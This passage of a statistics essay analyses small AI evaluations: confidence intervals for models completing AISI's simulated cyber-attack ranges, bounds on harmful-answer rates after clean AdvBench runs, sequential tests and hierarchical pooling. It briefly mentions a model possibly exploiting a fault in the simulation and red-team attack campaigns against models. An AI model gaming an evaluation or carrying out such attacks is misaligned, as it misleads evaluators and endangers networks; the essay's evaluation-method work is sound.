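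Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a credible interval from a flat prior, both of which came close to their stated coverage at every sample size. They consider the exact interval too wide for ordinary use. That is reasonable for an evaluator who cares about typical performance, but one who needs guaranteed coverage at every possible rate may accept the extra width.

The flat prior does well in this simulation partly by construction. If the true rates come from a flat distribution, a 95% credible interval based on that distribution contains them 95% of the time on average. The researchers therefore repeated the simulation with true rates concentrated around one half, or around high or low values, while still using the flat prior. The credible intervals were then too wide for small samples, but they generally contained the true rate at least as often as the normal approximation's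 intervals did. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so its good performance doesn't depend on a match between the prior and the true rates.

None of this shows that an interval for The Last Ones has the right coverage. The simulations assume that each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed probability, and nobody knows the true completion rate to compare with the observed three in ten.

### Whether the newer checkpoint is better

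The newer checkpoint finished six times and the older one three times, but the difference could easily be luck. *evalci* (2026), a paper describing a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. If a model with a true completion rate of 45% were tested twice, with ten attempts each time, there would be a 26% chance that the two counts differed by three or more.

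Fisher's exact test compares the two checkpoints without assuming a particular success rate. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the checkpoint made no difference, the results would be like 20 cards shuffled and dealt ten to each checkpoint. The newer checkpoint would receive six or more of the nine completions 18.5% of the time, and so would the older one. The two-sided test adds these probabilities and gives p ≈ 0.37. This is higher than 26% because the test fixes the total at nine completions, which can't split evenly or with a gap of two.

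With flat priors, the posterior is Beta(4, 8) for the older checkpoint's rate and Beta(7, 5) for the newer one's. These posteriors give a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher, even though most researchers would call the p-value from the same 20 attempts far from significant.

Both calculations are correct. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoints were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good. The 90% is the probability, given the results and the flat priors, that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher, even if only trivially. The 95% credible interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points in favour of the older checkpoint to about 60 in favour of the newer one.

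The two answers are also closer than they look. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 proof that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian comparison with unusually cautious priors. Here those priors add one completion to the older checkpoint's results and one failure to the newer one's. With these priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint is better is 81.5%, which is 100% minus the 18.5% from the card-dealing calculation. The rest of the difference between 0.37 and 0.9 arises because the two-sided test also counts gaps in the opposite direction.

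Which figure is more useful depends on the reader. A security team deciding which checkpoint to guard more closely can act on a 90% probability. Someone who wants to announce a measured improvement has a weaker case, because the 90% depends on assuming, before testing, that the two rates are unrelated. An evaluator who expected two versions of one model to perform almost identically would get a lower probability, and one who expected further training to help would get a higher one.

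AISI also had evidence from its second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint finished in three of ten attempts and the older one had never finished. On The Last Ones alone, if the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

Equal counts are also inconclusive. GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos checkpoint each completed the attack in three of ten attempts, but with flat priors, the 95% credible interval for the difference between their underlying completion rates runs from −36 to +36 percentage points.

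### What ten attempts do establish

One genuine completion is enough to show, without a prior or an interval, that a model *can* finish the range under the test conditions. A completion might not be genuine if the judge scored it wrongly or the model exploited a fault in the simulation.

NIST later ran The Last Ones with Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), which completed it in one of ten attempts. The exact interval for its completion rate is 0.3% to 44.5%, so the true rate could be far below one in ten. NIST still concluded that Kimi K3 could autonomously attack small, weakly defended networks, nearly the same conclusion AISI had drawn from three completions. Two more completions add little to a claim about what a model can do, beyond reassurance that the first was not an accident.

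Failing an evaluation is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than passing is that it has one. The first Mythos checkpoint failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the simulation three times.

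McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a model may fail because it ran out of tokens rather than because the task was beyond it. This may explain some of the failures here, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more. The data are consistent with anywhere from three to ten of the same ten attempts succeeding with no limit, so that number is only partially identified.

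The rate matters again when an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attacker can make ten more independent attempts with no penalty for failing. If the true rate is 6.7%, the bottom of the exact interval, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%. At 30% it is 97%, and averaging over the flat-prior posterior gives 94%. An attacker facing real defenders might not get ten attempts, because a failed one could raise the alarm and end the campaign. Failure had no such consequence on the range, so we can't tell from its results how much repeated attempts would help in practice.

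The model's success rate on other networks is even more uncertain. In Miller's terms, the test is one question with ten answers, so it can't be used to estimate the variation between questions. A thousand more attempts would give a very precise success rate for The Last Ones, but would not establish how often the model would succeed on a different network. The contrast between The Last Ones and Cooling Tower suggests that the variation between networks is large.

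AISI has since built a harder range, "Zero Energy", with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to success. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The uncertainty that remains after a perfect record depends on the number of runs. Five successes in five give an exact interval of 48% to 100% for the success rate, and 50 in 50 give 93% to 100%.

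According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI said its findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do, since better tools or a larger budget could only add to what they had already shown. But the floor applies to performance in the simulation, which had no human defenders and where a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. The test covered one network, so it cannot establish the success rate across many networks that "reliably" implies.

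### What the completed steps add

AISI also recorded how many of the 32 steps each attempt completed. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps, and the next best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, or half. Pass-or-fail scoring would not have distinguished Opus 4.6 from a model that never got past the first step. Counting steps therefore helps evaluators notice a developing capability before the first full success.

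The three finished attempts account for 96 of the first checkpoint's total of about 220 steps, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged just under 18. When Mythos Preview failed, it got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average, and most of its lead came from the attempts it finished.

The average number of steps completed would have been a poor substitute for the number of completions. An average of 22 steps out of 32 is consistent with any completion rate from 0% to 69%, where the upper limit assumes that every unfinished attempt completes no steps. The minimal-assumption approach gives that whole range. The maximum-entropy distribution over the 33 possible scores, from 0 to 32, gives a completion rate of 7.7% when the mean is 22. At that rate, the chance of three or more completions in ten attempts would be only about 4%.

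Maximum entropy probably does badly here because it spreads the probability smoothly over neighbouring scores. Scores on a chain of steps are likely to cluster, since a model that gets past the hardest step may face few obstacles after it. Someone who knew this about the simulated network could build it into the calculation, but they couldn't learn it from the average score.

Average step counts also have sampling uncertainty. The first checkpoint completed 32 steps in three attempts and averaged just under 18 in the other seven, so the standard error of its mean is at least 2.2 steps, however those seven were distributed. Some steps are also much harder than others, so models with similar averages may differ in ability. In NIST's runs, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about as far as Opus 4.6 had in AISI's runs, but Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and Opus 4.6 had not finished at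 all.

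## No harmful output in several hundred prompts

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 requests for harmful help. If a model answers all of them harmlessly, its observed rate of harmful answers is zero, but that doesn't show it can never give one. The result limits how high the true rate can be, though it is much weaker evidence that the model will stay harmless over a long period of use.

We assume for now that the prompts are independent draws from the population the claim covers, that the model answers each prompt once, and that the judge makes no mistakes.

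### The highest rate that fits a clean test

If the true rate is p, the chance that a single answer is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n answers in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 520 prompts, that chance is 59% at a rate of 0.1%, 7% at 0.5% and 0.5% at 1%. The exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which it falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 520, the bound is 0.574%, or about 1 in 174. A model with a higher rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

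There is a shortcut known as the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Here that gives 0.577%, or 1 in 173. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to medical researchers in 1983, in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

The bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk that it is too low. A two-sided 95% interval, like the exact intervals for AISI's network attacks, splits that risk equally between its two ends, which would raise the upper bound to 0.71%.

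The assumption of independence matters more than this choice. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates. If the 520 prompts were really 52 requests, each worded ten ways, the bound would rise to roughly 1.1% with a correlation of 0.1 between wordings, and to 5.6% with perfect correlation. When no output is harmful, every answer has the same score, so the results can't be used to estimate the correlation or choose between these figures.

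### The next 100,000 prompts

Laplace's rule of succession gives an expected rate of (0 + 1)/(520 + 2), or 1/522. The rule assumes a flat prior, which gives a Beta(1, 521) posterior. The 95% upper limit of this posterior equals the exact bound after 521 clean prompts. The Jeffreys prior and the imprecise beta model with s = 2 also put the limit below 1%. The methods' predictions differ far more for another 100,000 independent prompts from the same population.

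| Method | Expected rate | 95% upper limit | Chance of no harm in 100,000 more prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | none | 0.574% | almost 0 to 100% |
| Flat prior | 0.19% | 0.573% | 0.5% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.10% | 0.37% | 7% |
| Imprecise beta, s = 2 | 0 to 0.38% | at most 0.91% | 0.003% to 100% |

Under the flat prior, the chance that the next m answers are all harmless is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), here 521/100,521. The chance of a second harmless run as long as the first (m = n) is only about one half. The evaluator would need about 9.9 million harmless answers to reach a 99% chance that the next 100,000 are also harmless.

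Every rate from 0 to 0.574% is consistent with the exact bound. If the true rate is one in a million, there is a 90% chance that the next 100,000 answers are all harmless. If it is one in 10,000, the chance is about one in 22,000. But a model would pass the 520-prompt test 99.9% of the time at the lower rate and 95% of the time at the higher rate, so passing barely distinguishes them.

The 0.5% is therefore low mostly because of the flat prior. A model is unlikely to stay harmless for 100,000 prompts unless its rate is around one in 100,000 or lower. Before the test, the flat prior gives such rates a probability of 0.001%, and the clean result raises that to about 0.5%.

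An evaluator with a slightly different prior can reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the rate is exactly zero and spread the other 90% evenly over all rates. After 520 clean prompts, the probability that the rate is zero and the probability of no harm in the next 100,000 prompts are both 98%. The 95% upper limit also drops to zero, so the agreement in the table holds only for priors that put no extra probability on a rate of exactly zero.

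Reliability engineers sometimes use such priors. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*. Being 99% confident that a safety system will work on all of 1,000 occasions requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000, and for 10,000 occasions about one in a million. But someone who is 99% confident that the software has no faults can be 99% confident about any number of occasions. The researchers consider this belief plausible for a design simple enough that its makers had a chance of getting it right. It is much harder to defend for a language model, which is not simple and picks its words partly at random, so a harmful answer usually has some probability, however small.

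### Starting from a partial belief

Evaluators usually know something about a model besides its test results, such as how its developer trained it and how similar models behaved. This knowledge might justify a statement like "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most 0.1%", but probably not a complete distribution over all possible rates. Conservative Bayesian inference lets evaluators use such a statement without assuming anything more about the rate. They consider every prior that agrees with the statement and report the conclusion from the least favourable one.

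Suppose the evaluator wants to claim, after 520 clean prompts, that the rate is at most 0.5%. The worst allowed prior puts the whole 90% exactly at 0.1%, the rate in the favourable range least likely to produce a clean test. It puts the remaining 10% just above 0.5%, because the lowest rates that would make the claim false are the most likely to produce a clean test. A rate of 20% would almost certainly have produced a harmful output within a few dozen prompts.

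The chance of a clean test is 59.4% at a rate of 0.1% and 7.4% at 0.5%. The lowest possible confidence in the claim is therefore

(0.9 × 0.594) ÷ (0.9 × 0.594 + 0.1 × 0.074) = 98.6%.

The result depends heavily on the initial belief:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence after 520 clean prompts that it is at most 0.5% | Clean prompts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
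| 10% | 47% | 1,282 |
| 50% | 89% | 734 |
| 90% | 98.6% | 187 |

The exact bound uses no prior and needs 598 clean prompts to reach 0.5%. The conservative method can require fewer prompts because it also uses the evaluator's other evidence. Whether that is an advantage depends on how good the evidence is, and a developer who wants to release a model has a reason to be optimistic about it. But a sceptical reader can replace the 90% with 50% and repeat the calculation in a minute, which would be harder with a full prior distribution.

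Under this conservative approach, no number of clean prompts in this example would support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%, because the 90% prior probability might sit exactly at 0.1%. The worst-case prior also depends on the question. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes the worst-case prior for the expected failure rate. With 90% prior confidence and 520 clean prompts, the highest possible expected rate is about 0.11%, and the prior that produces it puts the remaining 10% near 0.3%. Reusing that prior to judge the 0.5% claim would give 100% confidence in the claim, although the correct worst case is 98.6%.

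The method also barely improves predictions about long periods of use. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that the rate of harmful output is at most one in ten million. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful output raises the worst-case chance of no harm in 100,000 prompts from 89.1% to 89.4%.

### Flight software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into these problems when computers took over critical functions in aircraft. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the best-known requirement for civil aircraft, which is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The requirement is not absurd, because even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, demonstrating with 95% confidence that a system meets the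 requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also explain why software is harder to certify than many mechanical parts. A beam that holds a heavy load will normally hold a lighter one, so one test covers many cases. Software can fail on one combination of inputs even if it works on all similar ones. Likewise, a model that refuses 520 harmful requests might still answer a rewording of one of them.

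In the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. An engineer testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait is only 16 days.

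Evaluators of language models have part of this advantage, since they can run many copies of a model at once. But Butler and Finelli note that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. People who judge thousands of chatbot answers face the same difficulty.

Driverless cars are a closer comparison, because they also rely on machine learning and occasional failures are hard to avoid. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, start from a RAND Corporation study. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a maker would need 275 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless car is at least as safe.

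With conservative Bayesian inference, the required distance depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who was 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who was 10% confident needs 476 million.

To support a claim of at most 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 190 million miles if nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with one death the same assessor needs 3.9 billion miles, about 20 times as many. Under a flat prior, one death raises the distance from about 730 million miles to 1.15 billion.

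The conservative method reacts so strongly to a death because the death changes the worst prior. With no deaths, the worst prior puts the favourable 90% of the probability at the target rate. After a death, it puts that 90% at the lowest rate the assessor considers technically possible, one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death is extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the favourable part of the prior. This may be too severe for an assessor who never seriously believed the rate could be that low, and they could state a more realistic lower limit.

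Developers update cars and language models frequently, so assessors need to know how much one version's clean record contributes to the next. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence it needs 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed. The 20% of doubt includes the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is bad, which the old version's miles cannot rule out.

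Even if we are certain that the new version is better, we can't simply reuse the old version's failure-rate distribution as a prior. Littlewood and colleagues show that doing so can make predictions too optimistic. For example, suppose the old version might be either excellent or dreadful. A few clean tests would rule out "dreadful". But if the new version has improved from dreadful to merely poor, it could pass the same tests much more easily.

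### How many clean prompts a claim needs

Kaur calculates how much finding no harmful output in tests of various sizes should change someone's mind about a model. Her single-author preprint comes from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check the arithmetic with a calculator. She compares a given harm rate with half that rate because developers often claim to have halved the rate of harmful answers.

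At a rate of 1%, each answer has a 99% chance of being harmless, while at 0.5% the chance is 99.5%. Each clean prompt therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005. After 138 clean prompts, the odds have doubled. The numbers rise about tenfold each time the rate falls tenfold:

| What the clean test should achieve | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
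| Double the odds in favour of half this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Multiply those odds by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Have less than a 5% chance of occurring at this rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

The size of the shift the evaluator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who begins with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. The regulator needs the odds to shift by a factor of 100 to approve the release, which takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

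Likelihood ratios compare two rates and don't show that either is plausible. After 520 clean prompts, the odds in favour of a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate have risen by a factor of almost 14, but a model with a 0.5% rate would have had only a 7% chance of producing no harmful output. The upper bound would be more useful to most readers because it doesn't require them to choose two rates in advance.

The ratios are more useful for explaining how one failure can outweigh an otherwise clean test. Suppose the two candidate rates of harmful output are 0.001% and 0.0005%. A model with either rate would almost certainly answer all 520 prompts harmlessly, so a clean result moves the odds between the rates by only about 0.3%. One harmful answer is very unlikely at either rate, but it is almost twice as likely at the higher one, so it nearly doubles the odds in favour of that rate.

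At higher rates the clean result is more informative. When the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by almost 14. A single harmful answer in 520 also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because we would expect about five from a model with a rate of 1%. According to Kaur, the two results carry equal weight in a test of this size when the rate is about 0.13%.

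Evaluators can learn more from each attempt if they search for harmful answers instead of sending a fixed list of prompts. Kaur imagines a campaign by expert attackers that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answer to raise the odds by the same factor that a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, its failure raises the odds of safety by a factor of only 1.5.

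These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. To estimate how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, evaluators need a model they know is unsafe. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but rarely publish how often their attackers succeed against them. Each campaign also counts as only one attempt, even if the attacker sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply. Counting the messages as 100 attempts would greatly exaggerate what a failed campaign shows.

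### Setting the rules before the test

An evaluator can instead decide in advance what result would justify calling a model safe. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold for the rate of harmful answers, such as 1%, and concludes that the model's rate is lower only if a model at the threshold would have been unlikely to give so few. With a 1% threshold and a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate is lower, this takes 299 prompts if there are no harmful answers, 473 if there is one and 628 if there are two.

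The smallest test that can support the claim is also the one that a good model is most likely to fail. If the true rate is 0.1%, a model has a 74% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful answer. This chance of supporting a true claim is the test's power. With 628 prompts and an allowance of two harmful answers, the power is 97%. A test with 100 prompts has no power for this claim, because even a result with no harmful answers gives an upper bound of 3%.

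Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and report that several widely cited findings that a capability was absent lacked the statistical power to support the policy claims made about them. Claims that a capability is absent can be an important part of a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. UK AISI considers evidence that a model *cannot* do something dangerous a good argument when the model's capabilities are low enough, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold.

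Evaluators often test for many capabilities at once, which gives them more chances to be wrong. With ten capabilities and a 5% risk of error for each, the chance of at least one false all-clear could be as high as 40% if all ten were at the threshold and the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, divides the 5% among the ten tests, so each capability needs 528 clean prompts instead of 299.

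Sequential testing can reduce the number of prompts needed. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) updates the odds between two hypotheses after every observation and stops when they reach a set threshold. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 1.009, and each harmful answer divides them by ten. With the thresholds in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), the evaluator accepts the lower rate if the odds rise by a factor of 19 and the higher rate if they fall by that factor.

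A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 326 prompts. If it gives one, it can still pass, but only after 581 prompts in total. If the true rate of harmful answers is 0.1%, the test takes about 420 prompts on average, a third fewer than the fixed test's 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

The test is less informative about rates in between. A model with a rate of 0.5% might pass or fail. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) gives the usual justification, that mistakes in this range have negligible practical consequences. That may not be true for harmful answers, since 0.5% is five times the rate the evaluator regards as acceptable. The evaluator can bring the two rates closer together, but the test will then need more prompts.

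The developer must also set the stopping rule before testing begins. Otherwise, they could run 299 prompts, find a harmful answer, and try fresh sets until one produces no harmful answers. A model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully has a 5% chance of passing each time, but a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Anyone who saw only the successful attempt would calculate a reassuring upper bound on the harmful-answer rate.

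To check a developer's claim, readers need at least the number of harmful answers and the number of independent trials. In nine public documents about major models, Kaur found only one result that gave both numbers exactly for a yes-or-no measure of harm. It comes from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%.

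The rate of harmful answers is still uncertain, because Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and reported only how many prompts were flagged. If a prompt was flagged when at least one of its five answers was harmful, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. If none of the 328 prompts had been flagged, the 95% upper bound on the rate per prompt would still have been 0.9%, or about 1 in 110.

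## Small evaluations in several domains, analysed together

Suppose a model writes programs in three languages. It solves 45 of 50 tasks in Python, 40 of 50 in Java and 2 of 5 in COBOL. The evaluator has only five COBOL tasks because good ones are hard to write. These five results alone leave the COBOL success rate almost unknown. The exact 95% interval is 5% to 85%, and a flat prior gives 12% to 78%.

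The evaluator may suspect that a model this good at Python and Java has some ability in COBOL. Two recent methods use this idea by estimating several domains together, so that results in one affect the estimates for the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a single prior. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents HIP-LLM, which uses a credal set. HIP-LLM follows the minimal-assumption approach, since it reports every result its priors allow. HiBayES reports one distribution, as the maximum-uncertainty approach does, but its prior is far from the most spread-out one available.

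### Partial pooling

The evaluator could estimate the COBOL rate from the COBOL tasks alone, which gives 40%, or from all 105 tasks together, which gives 83%. Partial pooling is a compromise that assumes each language has its own success rate and that the three rates come from one shared distribution.

HIP-LLM uses a beta distribution, Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν), where μ is the average rate across languages and ν describes how tightly the rates cluster around it. If μ and ν are known, the estimate for a language with k successes in n tasks is

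(k + μν)/(n + ν).

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding ν earlier tasks in each language, of which a share μ succeeded. If μ is 80% and ν is 10, the COBOL estimate becomes (2 + 8)/(5 + 10), or 67%, with a 95% credible interval of 42% to 87%. The Python estimate, which is based on ten times as many tasks, falls only from 90% to 88%, and the Java estimate stays at 80%.

If success rates follow this distribution, pooling reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error of a five-task estimate from 17 percentage points to 10.

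In practice, the evaluator has to infer μ and ν from the same results, and three languages provide very little evidence about how alike languages are. The table keeps μ at 80% and varies ν:

| ν | COBOL estimate | Probability of all three results, relative to ν = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 67% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 76% | 1 |

The results are less than twice as probable under the best of these values of ν as under the worst, so they are only weak evidence about which value is right. Yet the COBOL estimate changes by 16 points across these values, so it depends heavily on what the evaluator assumed about ν before the test.

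### A single prior

HiBayES works with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. Its simplest model draws each domain's log-odds from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and unknown standard deviation σ. A small σ means the domains are alike, so it has the same effect as a large ν. The evaluator puts priors on the mean and σ, and a computer draws thousands of samples from the posterior.

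Luettgau and colleagues first applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, with 95% intervals no more than five points wide. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall rate midway between the two domains, so the benchmarks' sizes don't influence it. But this assumes that the model is used equally for both, and someone who uses it only for coding will see a success rate of 47%.

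The prior on σ in this example is strongly informative, although Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative" and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call them non-informative. It gives a 95% probability that σ is below 0.2. Around an average rate of 80%, a σ of 0.2 pools about as strongly as a ν of 150, and a σ of 0.1 as strongly as a ν of more than 600. Under such a prior, two successes in five would leave the COBOL estimate only about one point below the average. Domains typically differ by a few points under this prior, but Claude's rates for coding and reasoning differed by 37. Thousands of answers were enough to override the prior, but a handful would not have been.

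Evaluators using HiBayES can change the prior and compare different statistical models of the same results. The comparison uses a score called WAIC, which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data of the same kind. WAIC measures how probable the fitted model makes the observed results and subtracts a penalty for the model's flexibility.

The main example uses GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants. Four language models attempted its 165 tasks about ten times each, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks they either succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial model fits this pattern badly because it predicts more tasks with intermediate success rates. A beta-binomial model, which allows many tasks to have success rates near 0 and 100%, had a better WAIC.

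In this comparison, the beta-binomial model beat a null model without reasoning effort, which Luettgau and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning effort matters. But the null model also used an ordinary binomial distribution, so some or all of the advantage could come from handling all-or-nothing tasks better. The estimated effects are more direct evidence. More reasoning helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and helped o1 on easy and medium tasks but not clearly on hard ones.

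### Does it work with little data?

Luettgau and colleagues say HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which would be valuable because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. But their low-data example, GAIA, has 11,650 results in total, though only about ten attempts per task in each setting. The true success rates are also unknown, so the example can't show whether the intervals contain them as often as they should.

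In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, the estimated effects of reasoning on an agent benchmark were four times less sensitive to the amount of data with HiBayES-style models than with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. This stability is useful but doesn't establish accuracy, since an estimate that stays close to the common mean regardless of a small domain's results would also be very stable.

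Luettgau and colleagues' rule for declaring two models equivalent is riskier with small samples. If one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's, they conclude that the models perform equally well. GPT-5.5 and the older Mythos checkpoint had the same number of successes in ten attempts each at AISI's network attack, so analysing them separately with the same prior would give identical intervals. Under the rule, they would count as equivalent, even though so few attempts leave room for a large difference. A safer test would set a limit on how large a difference can be without mattering, and check whether the interval for the difference stays within that limit.

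### A range of priors

HIP-LLM organises tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains, such as basic Python and data science. Subdomains in the same domain share a beta distribution, as the three programming languages did above, but results in one domain don't affect the estimates for another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep domains separate because, they argue, tasks like coding and legal analysis depend on different skills. An evaluator who disagrees can put such tasks in the same domain.

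The average rate μ has a Beta(a, b) prior, and ν has a gamma prior (a distribution over positive numbers) with parameters c and d. The evaluator gives a range for each of the four parameters. In the main experiments, a and b run from 1 to 12 and c and d from 1 to 25, so the prior mean of μ can be anything from 8% to 92%, and the prior mean of ν anything from 0.04, which is almost no pooling, to 25. The software calculates posteriors for 160 combinations of parameter values per domain and reports the band they form. For any success rate, such as 80%, the band gives the lowest and highest probability that the true rate is below that value.

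Choosing ranges that reflect an expert's beliefs is difficult. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues imagine an expert who expects a success rate between 80% and 90%, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations. They translate this into a range of 24 to 90 for a and 3 to 20 for b. But the method allows every combination of the two, including a = 24 with b = 20, which implies an expected rate of 55%, and a = 90 with b = 3, which implies 97%. The resulting band is wider than the expert's beliefs justify. Keeping only the combinations that match those beliefs would fix this.

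### Weighting by use

To estimate overall reliability, HIP-LLM weights each subdomain by its share of use. Suppose half of a company's requests are for Python, 30% for Java and 20% for COBOL. Without pooling, the estimated overall success rate is 77%, and the normal approximation that Miller recommends gives an interval of 67% to 87%. The five COBOL tasks account for 72% of the estimate's variance, so adding a few COBOL tasks would improve the estimate more than adding the same number of Python tasks.

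With pooling, the overall estimate is between 81% and 82% for every ν from 5 to 50. This narrow range shows only that the choice of ν has little effect on the estimate. It doesn't account for sampling uncertainty, and the unpooled estimate of 77% falls outside it.

A model's overall score can depend considerably on the weight given to each domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but 55% on RACE-H, a school reading test. If RACE-H's weight rises from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's weighted accuracy falls from 87% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same change lowers its weighted accuracy only from 89% to 85%.

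These weights are hypothetical, and the defaults are based on the sizes of the benchmarks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that such weights can't replace data on real use. In their comparison of models, the list of accuracies puts Claude Haiku 3.5 first of four models on RACE-H and GPT-4o last, but the description of the posteriors puts Haiku last. This contradiction makes their ranking of the models unreliable until someone resolves it.

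### The chance of no failures

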